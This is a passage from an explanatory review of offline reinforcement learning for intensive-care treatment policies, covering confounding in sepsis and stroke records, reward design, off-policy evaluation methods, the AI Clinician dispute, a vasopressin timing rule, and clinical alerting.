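The team could have patched the neural networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but decided not to use them on patients because nobody could see what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that they were safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method that gives each factor a single weight. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but the team could correct this by changing asthma's weight.

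Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the rest. The model produces a graph of how each factor changes the predicted risk, and it was slightly more accurate than the logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, and they would remove or redraw the graphs for both factors if further investigation confirmed it.

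This kind of repair depends on an expert noticing that something looks wrong. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but a policy that recommends slightly less fluid for one group of sepsis patients would not look wrong, because nobody knows the right dose. Even after finding a false pattern, the expert has to set the new value by judgement. Too few asthma patients in the records went without aggressive care to show how high their risk would have been.

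### When care turns to comfort

In intensive care, a doctor may also reduce treatment because the patient is dying. When recovery is no longer realistic, doctors and families often agree to stop prolonging life and concentrate on comfort, and the doctors then withdraw vasopressors. If the record doesn't say why, the data show only a very ill patient whose doctor lowered the dose.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, investigate what software learns from cases in which doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment. They cite research in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed such withdrawal ranged from 0% to 84%. They focus on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe stress, as in septic shock. Guidelines recommend more intensive treatment when lactate is high,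 but doctors are also most likely to turn to comfort care when it is very high.

Suppose that among 100 patients with moderately raised lactate, doctors are trying to save 95 and give them 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, while the other 5 are on comfort care and get none. The average dose is 0.19. Among 100 patients with very high lactate, doctors are trying to save 60 and give them 0.30, while the other 40 are on comfort care and get none. The average dose falls to 0.18, even though the patients doctors are trying to save get more.

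A model that learns the average treatment will recommend less treatment for a patient in worse shock. Ren and Liao call this *toxic mimicry*, in which software learns a harmful pattern in the records as if it were good treatment. A rule based on survival could make the opposite error. Because death follows each withdrawal of vasopressors in the records, the rule would recommend continuing them even for patients they can no longer help.

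#### Two models and three audits

Ren and Liao trained two neural networks on data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. Both networks use the previous 24 hours of data to suggest doses of fluid and vasopressor.

The Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT) is close to plain imitation. It is trained to reproduce the doctors' doses from the patient's measurements, the doses already given and a number for the reward still to come. It can often predict the next dose by repeating the last one, but this also repeats the effects of a decision to withdraw treatment.

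The Historical Causal Transformer (HCT-RL) estimates the expected reward of each dose without taking past doses as input. It lowers its estimates for doses absent from the records and gives less weight to choices that doctors made very often for similar patients, but its training still includes some imitation.

The researchers then altered measurements in the test patients' records to see how the suggested doses changed. In the creatinine audit, they added random noise to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, expecting a sound model to react very little. In the lactate audit, they set lactate to 15 levels, from well below average to extremely high, and changed nothing else. Treatment should increase with lactate. In the blood pressure audit, they lowered blood pressure in ten steps, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate. Vasopressor doses should rise faster in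 the second case because the patient is in more danger.

| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value of the policy, from old records | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Creatinine audit: average change in dose | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Lactate audit: rank correlation of dose with lactate | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Blood pressure audit: faster rise when all three signs worsen | No | Yes |

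MedDT copied the doctors much more closely than HCT-RL did, and its estimated value was slightly higher. But as lactate rose, MedDT's treatment intensity fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. HCT-RL's treatment intensity increased at every level, by about 10% in total. A rank correlation of +1.00 means only that treatment intensity never fell as lactate rose, and it would have been the same if the total increase had been 1%.

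Ren and Liao repeated the creatinine and blood pressure audits on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital. In the blood pressure audit, MedDT now suggested less vasopressor when all three signs worsened than when blood pressure alone fell. They did not repeat the lactate audit.

#### How much the audits prove

The comfort-care explanation is plausible but unproven. Ren and Liao had no goal-of-care labels, so they couldn't remove comfort-care patients and check whether the strange response to lactate disappeared. They also followed the data preparation used for the AI Clinician, whose builders tried to exclude comfort-care patients. If they did the same, they had already removed many of the clearest cases of treatment withdrawal.

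The lactate audit may have contributed to the result. It raised lactate but left blood pressure and past doses unchanged. That combination is probably rare in the records, and neural networks can give erratic outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Guidelines tie vasopressor doses to blood pressure, so it's unclear how much the dose should rise when blood pressure hasn't changed. The audit also measured fluid and vasopressor together, so the result doesn't show which of the two MedDT reduced.

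It is equally hard to say why HCT-RL did better. The two models differ in whether they receive past doses, how they use rewards, how they weight the doctors' choices and whether they also learn to predict the patient's next state. HCT-RL's training also counts errors on active doses 21 times as heavily as errors on doses near zero, which by itself could make it less likely to copy withdrawals. Ren and Liao didn't test these features separately. The weighting of doctors' choices might even make HCT-RL more likely to copy withdrawals, because it favours rare choices, and stopping a vasopressor in a patient with severe shock may well be rare.

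The researchers trained each model from five random starting points, but the lactate and blood pressure results come only from the run that best reproduced the doctors' doses. They acknowledge that the variation between runs needs more study and that passing the audits wouldn't show that a policy improves survival.

Despite these limits, the lactate result shows that a model can copy doctors closely and have the higher estimated value while responding to a danger sign in the wrong direction. The study does not establish how often this happens or whether comfort care is the cause.

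### Choosing what counts as a good result

A policy is trained to maximize only what its reward measures. If the reward leaves out something important, the policy can do harm even when the data are perfect. In the same way, the software that used cost as a proxy for need passed over sicker patients.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, compared two rewards on the same patients. They used records of 47,144 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV to compute hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. One policy's reward counted only pain. The other's also counted death up to 30 days after discharge. For the combined policy, the total reward for a stay was in effect:

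−(average pain score ÷ maximum pain score) − 10 × (1 if the patient died, 0 if not)

A whole stay at maximum pain therefore cost 1 point, and a death cost 10. The pain-only policy used just the first term.

The researchers could not reliably calculate what would have happened to patients under either policy, so they measured how close the doctors' doses were to each policy's doses during each stay in the test set and compared this with which patients died. Closer agreement was associated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy (rank correlation 0.119) and lower mortality for the combined policy (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was also associated with less reported pain.

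The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy tended to suggest more opioid and less propofol than the doctors gave, while the combined policy did the reverse. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so their suggestions must have depended on signs of other illness in the measurements and earlier treatment.

These results are correlations, and Romero-Hernández and Camara name confounding by indication among the study's limits. Opioids are a normal part of comfort care, so patients who received the high doses that the pain-only policy prefers may already have been dying. The correlation for the combined policy is partly built in, because a reward for survival trains the software to prefer the doses that survivors received. If doctors give those doses to patients who are likely to live anyway, agreement with the policy will be associated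 with lower mortality in new patients too, whether or not the doses help. The correlations are also weak, although with more than 9,000 stays in the test set, even one of 0.119 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the study, the choice of reward changed the treatment suggested for the frailest patients, even though the training penalised both policies for moving away from the doctors' doses. These results don't show that the combined policy would save lives.

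Rewarding survival also causes problems. Ji and colleagues examined the record of a man who collapsed and was found to have advanced lung cancer. In their rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, the policy gave him very little fluid or vasopressor, and every simulated course of his illness ended with him alive at 90 days. No dose of either would have treated the tumour. Twelve days after the model's data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The reward counts his care as a failure (−100), although his doctors may already have known during his stay that comfort was the aim.

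The timing of the reward in the data can also mislead the model. The AI Clinician's data cover about three days, and some patients were still in intensive care when that period ended. Its developers attached the 90-day outcome at that point, so the model treated these patients as if they had left immediately, even though some were still on vasopressors. In the rebuilt version, 53% of simulated stays in which the patient survived ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 5% of such stays in the training data. Doctors would normally take a patient off the drug and watch for problems before discharge. Ji and colleagues suggest that the cut-off and the long time steps both contributed to the high simulated rate.

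### What conservative algorithms can repair

Many newer offline reinforcement learning methods are conservative, meaning they avoid or assign lower values to treatments with few examples in the records. The batch-constrained method that Sun and Tang use estimates how often doctors choose each action in a given state and rules out any action whose estimated frequency falls below a set threshold. Conservative Q-learning, which HCT-RL uses, lowers the estimated value of actions that the records don't contain. Other methods calculate a range of plausible values for each policy and choose the policy whose lowest plausible value is highest.

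These methods address a fault in the AI Clinician, which ignored sample size once a treatment had at least five cases. In the heart bypass patient's state, all six patients who had received the policy's preferred treatment survived. Of the 161 who had received the most common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the two treatments were equally good, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence for the policy's choice.

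Ji and colleagues found that this was common. They looked at the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the policy's preferred action. These states account for about a quarter of the training data, but the preferred action appeared only about six times in each, on average. In 99 of them, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87. A threshold of 5% would have ruled out most of these recommendations.

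Conservative methods don't remove confounding. In the 100-patient example, doctors gave treatment B to 30% of patients, which is above any reasonable minimum for how often a treatment must have been used. With 100 times as many patients in the same proportions, a cautious estimate of survival on B would be about 89%, well above the 80% for A. The software would choose the worse treatment with high statistical confidence, because conservative methods allow only for the uncertainty that comes from small samples.

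### Adjusting for what the records leave out

When the reason for a treatment is in the records, researchers can adjust for it, as in the calculation with 45 mild and 55 severe cases. Adding surgery, cancer and goals of care to a sepsis model would therefore help, if hospitals record them reliably and doctors sometimes choose different treatments for otherwise similar patients. If every severe case got treatment A, researchers could not calculate from the records how severe cases do on treatment B.

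When the data don't include the reason for a treatment, researchers need other variables to make up for the gap. A *proxy* is a recorded variable that tracks the missing one. For example, the number of times nurses check a patient might track how worried the staff are. An *instrument* affects which treatment a patient gets but has no other connection with the outcome. The doctor on duty could be an instrument if doctors favour different treatments and patients are assigned to them more or less by chance. A *negative control* is typically an outcome that the treatment can't affect. If it still differs between the treatment groups, the groups were probably different from the start.

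*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instrumental variables with a conservative algorithm and proves limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The proofs rest on strong assumptions, including that the instrument affects the patient only through the treatment. If the instrument is the doctor's preference between treatments, for example, this assumption fails when doctors who favour one treatment are also better at spotting complications. The data usually can't confirm such an assumption, so researchers have to justify it using what they know about how the hospital works.

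The supporting experiments are mostly simulations. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adjustment through proxies kept rewards high under strong confounding while a standard method got worse. But the researchers had created the hidden factor and knew that their proxies tracked it. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) covers cases where no such proxies are available. Its method builds several models of the world that all fit the records and uses them to estimate the uncertainty that hidden factors create. The method outperformed standard ones on simulated and real data with confounding, although it may need a lot of computation for large problems.

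A more modest approach is sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the analyst sets a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and gets a range of possible values for the policy. If the range is wide, the estimate shouldn't be trusted without more data.

A simple version works for the 100 patients. Someone who doesn't know their severity might assume that the patients who got A would have survived on B at the same 90% rate as those who did get it, and that the patients who got B would have survived on A at 80%. The analyst now allows each of these rates to be wrong by up to a certain number of percentage points:

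| Possible error in each rate | Survivors if everyone gets A | Survivors if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| Up to 5 points | 78.5–81.5 | 86.5–93.5 |
| Up to 10 points | 77–83 | 83–97 |
| Up to 20 points | 74–86 | 76–97 |

B is clearly better only if the possible error is below 10 points. In the divided table, about 70% of the patients who got A would have survived on B, so the assumed 90% was about 20 points too high. The analyst can't learn this from the records, but a doctor who knows which patients usually get A might be able to say that a 20-point error is realistic. In that case, the records don't justify sending an alert to doctors who choose A.

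## How can a policy be tested before any patient is treated by it?

A hospital can't responsibly try a new treatment policy on patients to see whether it works. Researchers therefore begin with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of patients treated by clinicians to estimate how a different policy would have performed. They estimate the policy's *value*, which *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines as the expected total reward when every decision follows the policy. The AI Clinician scores survival as +100 and death as −100, so a value of +60 means that 80% of patients survive, ignoring the discount for delayed rewards.

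The records show only what happened after the treatments doctors gave, but a new policy matters most where it would have chosen a different treatment. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes by giving extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, or by training a model to predict what the other treatments would have done.

### Giving past patients different weights

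*Importance sampling* counts each past patient more or less according to how well their treatment fits the new policy. For a patient with T decisions, the weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ μ(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) ÷ μ(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that clinicians chose it. If the policy would give a dose 80% of the time and clinicians gave it 40% of the time, that step doubles the patient's weight. Many learned policies recommend a single action in each state, so a patient gets a weight of zero if clinicians ever chose a different one. In *weighted importance sampling*, researchers multiply each patient's total reward by the weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.

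Take the earlier 100 patients and a policy of giving everyone treatment B:

| | Share who got B | Weight of each patient on B | Survivors on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity missing from the records | 30 of 100 | 3.3 | 27 of 30 |
| Severity recorded: mild cases | 25 of 45 | 1.8 | 24 of 25 |
| Severity recorded: severe cases | 5 of 55 | 11 | 3 of 5 |

If severity is left out, every patient on B has the same weight and the estimate is 90% survival, the same wrong answer as before. If severity is included, the estimate is 76%, which matches the earlier calculation. Importance sampling corrects for differences between patients only if the records contain them.

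The correction also makes the estimate less stable, because the five severe cases now carry 55% of the total weight. If one more of them had died, the estimate would have fallen by 11 points. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

It is 30 when all the patients on B count equally and about 15 when the weights allow for severity.

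With a sequence of decisions, the loss is much greater. Suppose a fixed policy recommends one action at each of ten steps, and clinicians match it half the time, independently at each step. They would match it throughout for 0.5¹⁰ of patients, or about 1 in 1,000. That is about 17 of the 17,083 sepsis admissions in the AI Clinician's Boston data. Over eighteen steps, the full three days, it would be about 1 in 262,000. Real decisions aren't independent, since a doctor who agrees with the policy at noon will probably agree at 4 p.m., so the actual numbers fall more slowly.

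Gottesman and colleagues report that a cohort of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy. If 80% of patients survive, a sample of 3,855 gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, while a sample of 36 gives about 13. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that old records are most reliable for refining current practice, because a policy close to what clinicians already do has a larger effective sample size.

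Researchers also have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities, and small errors can have large effects. If clinicians gave a dose 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the patient's weight doubles. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that their model of clinicians' choices tended to be most wrong where its probabilities were lowest, which is where the weights are largest. Calibration, a standard correction that brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies, made the largest weights even larger.

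Some studies cut off extreme weights. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does this and repeats the calculation without the cut-off as a check. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) instead mixes 5% random choice into its estimate of the clinicians' policy, so that no action has a probability close to zero. Both changes make the estimate steadier but bias it, because the weights no longer match the policy exactly.

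### Predicting the missing outcomes

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying weights. It trains a model to predict the total reward that follows each action if the new policy makes every later decision. The model has to satisfy

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

for the recorded steps, where r is the reward received, s′ is the patient's next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there. The software starts with a rough model, uses it to calculate the right-hand side for every recorded step, and fits a new model to the results. It repeats this until the predictions settle, then averages them over the patients' first states.

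Suppose a doctor gives fluid at noon and more fluid at 4 p.m., when the policy would have started a vasopressor. Importance sampling drops this patient. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the noon step and the patient's real condition at 4 p.m., then uses other patients who did receive a vasopressor to predict the rest. This uses far more of the data. But if hardly any similar patients received a vasopressor, the prediction is mostly guesswork, and the result may not show it. The method is also no better than importance sampling at detecting an unrecorded reason for the vasopressor.

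Reading a policy's value from the model that produced it is quick but tends to give too high an estimate, because the policy picks the treatments with the highest predicted rewards, and some of those predictions are high only by mistake. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), this shortcut gave values 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation across about 450 training runs on stroke records.

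*Doubly robust* methods use importance-weighted records to correct a prediction model's errors. In theory, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the clinicians' probabilities are right, but both can be wrong. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they often share inputs. For example, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* uses the same policy probabilities in its fitted Q-evaluation and its doubly robust estimate.

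### How accurate the estimates are when the truth is known

Researchers can check an estimate of a policy's value in a simulation, but not in hospital records, because nobody has treated those patients under the new policy. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick created eight artificial diseases with 16 treatments each. They trained policies on simulated trial data, estimated the policies' values from a further 131,072 patients per disease, and then ran the policies on new simulated patients to get the true values.

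| How the policy was trained | Typical error, weighted importance sampling | Typical error, regression model of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (imitation) | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 10.7 | 106.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 35.0 | 46.9 |

In one of the diseases, imitation scored about 24 points and conservative Q-learning about 79. An error of 11 might still leave the better policy ahead, but an error of 106 makes the estimate useless. The five methods tested worked reasonably well only for policies that behaved much like the one that generated the data.

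Hargrave and colleagues gave the methods favourable conditions. The simulated trial assigned treatments partly at random, so unrecorded differences in how ill patients were did not affect the choice, and the largest real trial of this design had 2,876 patients. However, the researchers tested a simpler regression model instead of fitted Q-evaluation. The results are a serious warning about importance sampling for policies that depart from usual care, but they are less informative about the newer methods.

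### The chart of agreement and mortality

Many readers are more persuaded by a simpler kind of evidence, a plot of mortality against the difference between each patient's actual dose and the policy's dose. The curve often forms a V, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. Komorowski and colleagues reported this pattern for the AI Clinician in its second set of hospitals.

A drug that has no effect at all can produce the same chart. Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the records and the policy recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.10 for all of them:

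| What the doctor sees | Patients | Dose given | Difference from the policy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 700 | 0.10 | 0 | 70 (10%) |
| Getting worse | 200 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 80 (40%) |
| Dying, on comfort care | 100 | 0 | −0.10 | 90 (90%) |

Mortality is lowest where the doctor gave the dose the policy recommends, and it rises where the doctor gave more or less. But giving everyone 0.10 would save nobody, because the dose makes no difference in this example. The pattern appears because doctors departed from the usual dose when they saw that a patient was in trouble. Any policy that recommends the usual dose will therefore look good on such a chart.

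A diagram in Gottesman and colleagues' guidelines shows that, as decisions accumulate over a hospital stay, the patients whose doctors have always agreed with the policy become a small group that no longer resembles the original one. Long, complicated stays give the doctor and the policy more chances to disagree, and the patients who have them are often the sickest.

Researchers can make the chart more useful by carefully adjusting it for recorded differences between patients. But the adjusted chart still shows only whether patients did better when their doctors agreed with the policy, not whether doctors would save more patients by agreeing with it.

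### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the AI Clinician with doctors and estimated that its policy had a reliably higher value. The highest of 500 noisy estimates will usually be too high, so they chose their model by a cautious estimate and tested it at other hospitals. These steps protect against a chance result in one dataset but not against confounding, since doctors in the other hospitals presumably also gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse.

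Gottesman and colleagues published their guidelines soon afterwards. They tell readers to check whether the software had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate effectively rests on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. They argue that until researchers have answered these questions, a high estimate can't settle how the AI Clinician compares with doctors. They don't claim to have shown that it is worse.

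Luo and colleagues tested the evaluation methods themselves on the same kind of sepsis data. They included policies that no doctor would accept, such as choosing doses at random or giving everyone the maximum. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering ten policies, nine measures, thirteen patient groups, three rewards and five repeats. The table gives some results for a reward based on an early-warning score, which subtracts points while a patient is at risk and when a patient dies. Values closer to zero are better, and the doctors' actual result was −4.39.

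| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (reinforcement learning) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

According to weighted importance sampling, random doses would be better than the doctors' treatment. According to the doubly robust method, every policy in the table would be far better than the doctors' treatment, and maximum doses for everyone would be second best. A method that produces such results can't be trusted when its estimates are higher for a learned policy than for the doctors' treatment.

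The reinforcement learning policies did generally beat the crude ones when the reward was based only on survival. Conservative Q-learning also did better than imitation on nearly every measure for some patients whose risk was falling quickly. Luo and colleagues used one dataset and their own versions of the methods, so they haven't shown that off-policy evaluation always fails. Their results still show why researchers should include a few absurd policies in every comparison, which takes little work and can expose a broken test.

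Ji and colleagues examined individual predictions instead of average scores. They picked states in which the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted unusually good outcomes, used the model to simulate what would happen next, and had the simulated courses compared with the patients' notes. This is how they found the heart bypass patient and the man with lung cancer. In one simulated course for the bypass patient, a large dose of vasopressor took about eight hours to have a visible effect on blood pressure, although the drug works within half an hour.

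The model also predicted discharge too early. Two of the five simulated courses for each patient ended within four hours. This is partly because the data's cut-off makes patients who are still in intensive care look as if they had left. The model isn't given the time a patient has already spent there, so it predicts some of these false endings at earlier steps. If most of those patients survived, the simulation rewards the policy for recoveries that haven't happened yet.

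Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two striking cases wouldn't prove much, because they went looking for extremes. More importantly, they counted 100 states with very few examples of the policy's recommended action. Of the policy's 87 vasopressor recommendations in those states, 49 were for large doses. Critics have not shown that the policy as a whole would cause more deaths, but the original claim that it improves on doctors is also unproven, because the estimate of its benefit depends on a method that can favour random doses, and some of the policy's most aggressive recommendations are based on a handful of patients.

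### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

The sepsis critics mostly argued that the benefit might be false. Kihun Rhee, a researcher at the South Korean company JLK, tried to disprove the apparent benefit of his own stroke treatment policy. He used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals and focused on 44,894 admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs to prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, once during the acute phase and again at discharge.

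The main reward was based on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death):

−(disability score ÷ 6) − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation to compare the learned policy with the doctors. The policy appeared slightly better, and more clearly so when the reward also penalised early worsening of the stroke. But a patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was on arrival. He therefore trained a second model to predict disability from information recorded before treatment. It explained 70% of the variation. The adjusted reward was

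−(disability score − predicted score) ÷ 6

so that a patient earned points only for doing better than expected. He made the same kind of adjustment to the penalty for early worsening.

| Reward | Apparent gain over doctors (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 (+0.0001 to +0.014) | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 (+0.006 to +0.014) | 0.0002 |
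| Disability adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 (−0.001 to +0.008) | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening both adjusted | +0.0025 (−0.002 to +0.007) | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 (+0.006 to +0.020) | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, adjusted | −0.0004 (−0.005 to +0.004) | 0.843 |

Even the gain of +0.0101 was small, about 6% of a one-point change in disability. When Rhee adjusted only the disability score and kept the raw penalty for early worsening, the result became −0.0065, so the policy looked worse than the doctors. He calls this *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward measures how ill patients were to begin with as well as what treatment did for them.

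A common check for confounding, the *E-value*, had not detected the problem. It is the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the gain of +0.0101 it was about 18, which normally suggests a robust finding, although Rhee had to use an unusual approximation to calculate it. But the E-value covers only unrecorded factors, and the severity was in the records.

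The cause of the fall in apparent benefit is unclear. If two policies start with the same patients, adjusting for each patient's predicted disability shifts both values by the same amount and should leave the difference unchanged, so something else must have changed. Fitted Q-evaluation may not have fully separated severity from treatment, which is close to Rhee's explanation, or training on the adjusted reward may have produced a different policy. The three-month adjustment also dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery, which changes what the reward measures. The one-year comparison doesn't have this problem, but its gain vanished too. The study therefore gives good evidence that the apparent benefit was fragile, but weaker evidence that prognosis alone produced it.

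Rhee lists several limits. The adjustment may have removed up to 27% of any real treatment effect, though correcting for this raises the three-month estimate only to about +0.0045. Almost all the recorded information stayed the same between the two decisions, so the study barely tested a sequence of treatments. The hospitals followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The study also can't rule out a gain too small for it to detect.

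Importance sampling could not have settled the question, because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the data, equivalent to fewer than 100 of the 44,894 patients. A separate analysis of 32,583 patients, done without reinforcement learning, found no significant difference in repeat strokes between the treatments compared. In another comparison, the estimated gain initially appeared smaller in hospitals whose doctors agreed more with the policy, possibly because they had less to learn from it. With the adjusted reward, this correlation across the 20 hospitals nearly disappeared, going from −0.495 to −0.026.

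### Earlier vasopressin in septic shock

The best favourable evidence concerns a narrower decision, when to add a second drug to raise blood pressure in septic shock. Patients usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin, but guidelines leave the timing open. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, computed a rule that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They used 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

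The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in these other hospitals, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of actual practice (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a small group of 628 California patients kept back for testing, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

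The researchers also made a much more careful version of the agreement chart. For every hour, they recorded whether the doctor's action matched the rule, and they adjusted for recorded differences between patients that changed over time. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the doctors, which shows that the test didn't favour just any policy, as some of the sepsis evaluations had.

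This evidence is stronger than the AI Clinician's in several ways. The rule makes one yes-or-no decision instead of choosing among 25 combinations of doses, and the result held across three outside datasets. The most obvious form of confounding should also make the rule look harmful, because it recommends more vasopressin, which doctors usually add when patients are getting worse.

Other kinds of confounding could still favour the rule. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, which could itself save lives. Hours in which the rule did not recommend starting the drug and the doctor did not start it also counted as agreement, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that a patient received vasopressin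 early. Doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but only 14% of these patients got it in the recommended hour.

The E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival about one and a half times as likely could explain the whole association. By the same formula, one that made both about 1.27 times as likely could bring the upper end of the confidence interval to 1. Close attention from an experienced team could plausibly have an effect of that size.

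Some results depended on the researchers' choices. The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for every part of the reward. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened it to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). Two checks in which no effect was expected found no statistically significant effect, but their intervals were wide enough to allow for a moderate bias.

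The kidney result is harder to believe. Agreement with the rule was associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47), a very large effect for the timing of one drug. Vasopressin may help the kidneys by raising the pressure at which they filter blood. But earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found neither a significant reduction in deaths nor much improvement in kidney problems, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study. An effect this large suggests that the adjustment may have missed important differences between patients.

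Clinicians have responded cautiously. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* draws on a separate observational study and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than "arbitrary time cutoffs", but it still considers early vasopressin reasonable for carefully selected patients. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the reported study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

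None of the earlier trials established the norepinephrine dose at which doctors should add vasopressin, so they don't refute the rule. The rule gives researchers a specific strategy to test, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

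## When should a deviation raise an alert?

A hospital with a well-tested policy still has to decide which deviations doctors should hear about. The vasopressin rule, for example, produces a new recommendation every hour. If the software sent an alert for every deviation, a doctor who had decided against the drug could get the same alert 24 times a day.

Software can pick out deviations in two ways. An *unusualness alert* fires when clinicians have rarely done the same thing for similar patients, and it needs only a model of the clinicians' policy. A *value alert* fires when a policy predicts a better result from a different treatment, so it also needs a prediction of outcomes.

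In the earlier example of 100 patients, neither treatment is rare, so an unusualness alert would never fire. A value alert would wrongly go to every doctor who picked A.

An unusualness alert flags departures from what most doctors do, so it can't detect an error that most doctors make. A value alert can detect such an error because it compares the predicted outcomes of treatments, but it can be wrong when those predictions are wrong.

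### Alerts about unusual decisions

A group at the University of Pittsburgh has tested alerts for unusual decisions in the most detail. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013) used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients at a large teaching hospital. They trained their models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and looked for unusual decisions in the care of 1,608 patients from 2005 and 2006.

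The software took a snapshot of each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. The snapshot included details such as the latest platelet count, how fast it was falling and the time since the last order for each drug. For each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs, a separate model estimated how likely doctors were to order it for such a patient in the next 24 hours. The score of a decision is

anomaly score = 1 − P(decision | patient's state)

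If 95% of similar patients get heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, leaving it out scores 0.95 and giving it scores 0.05.

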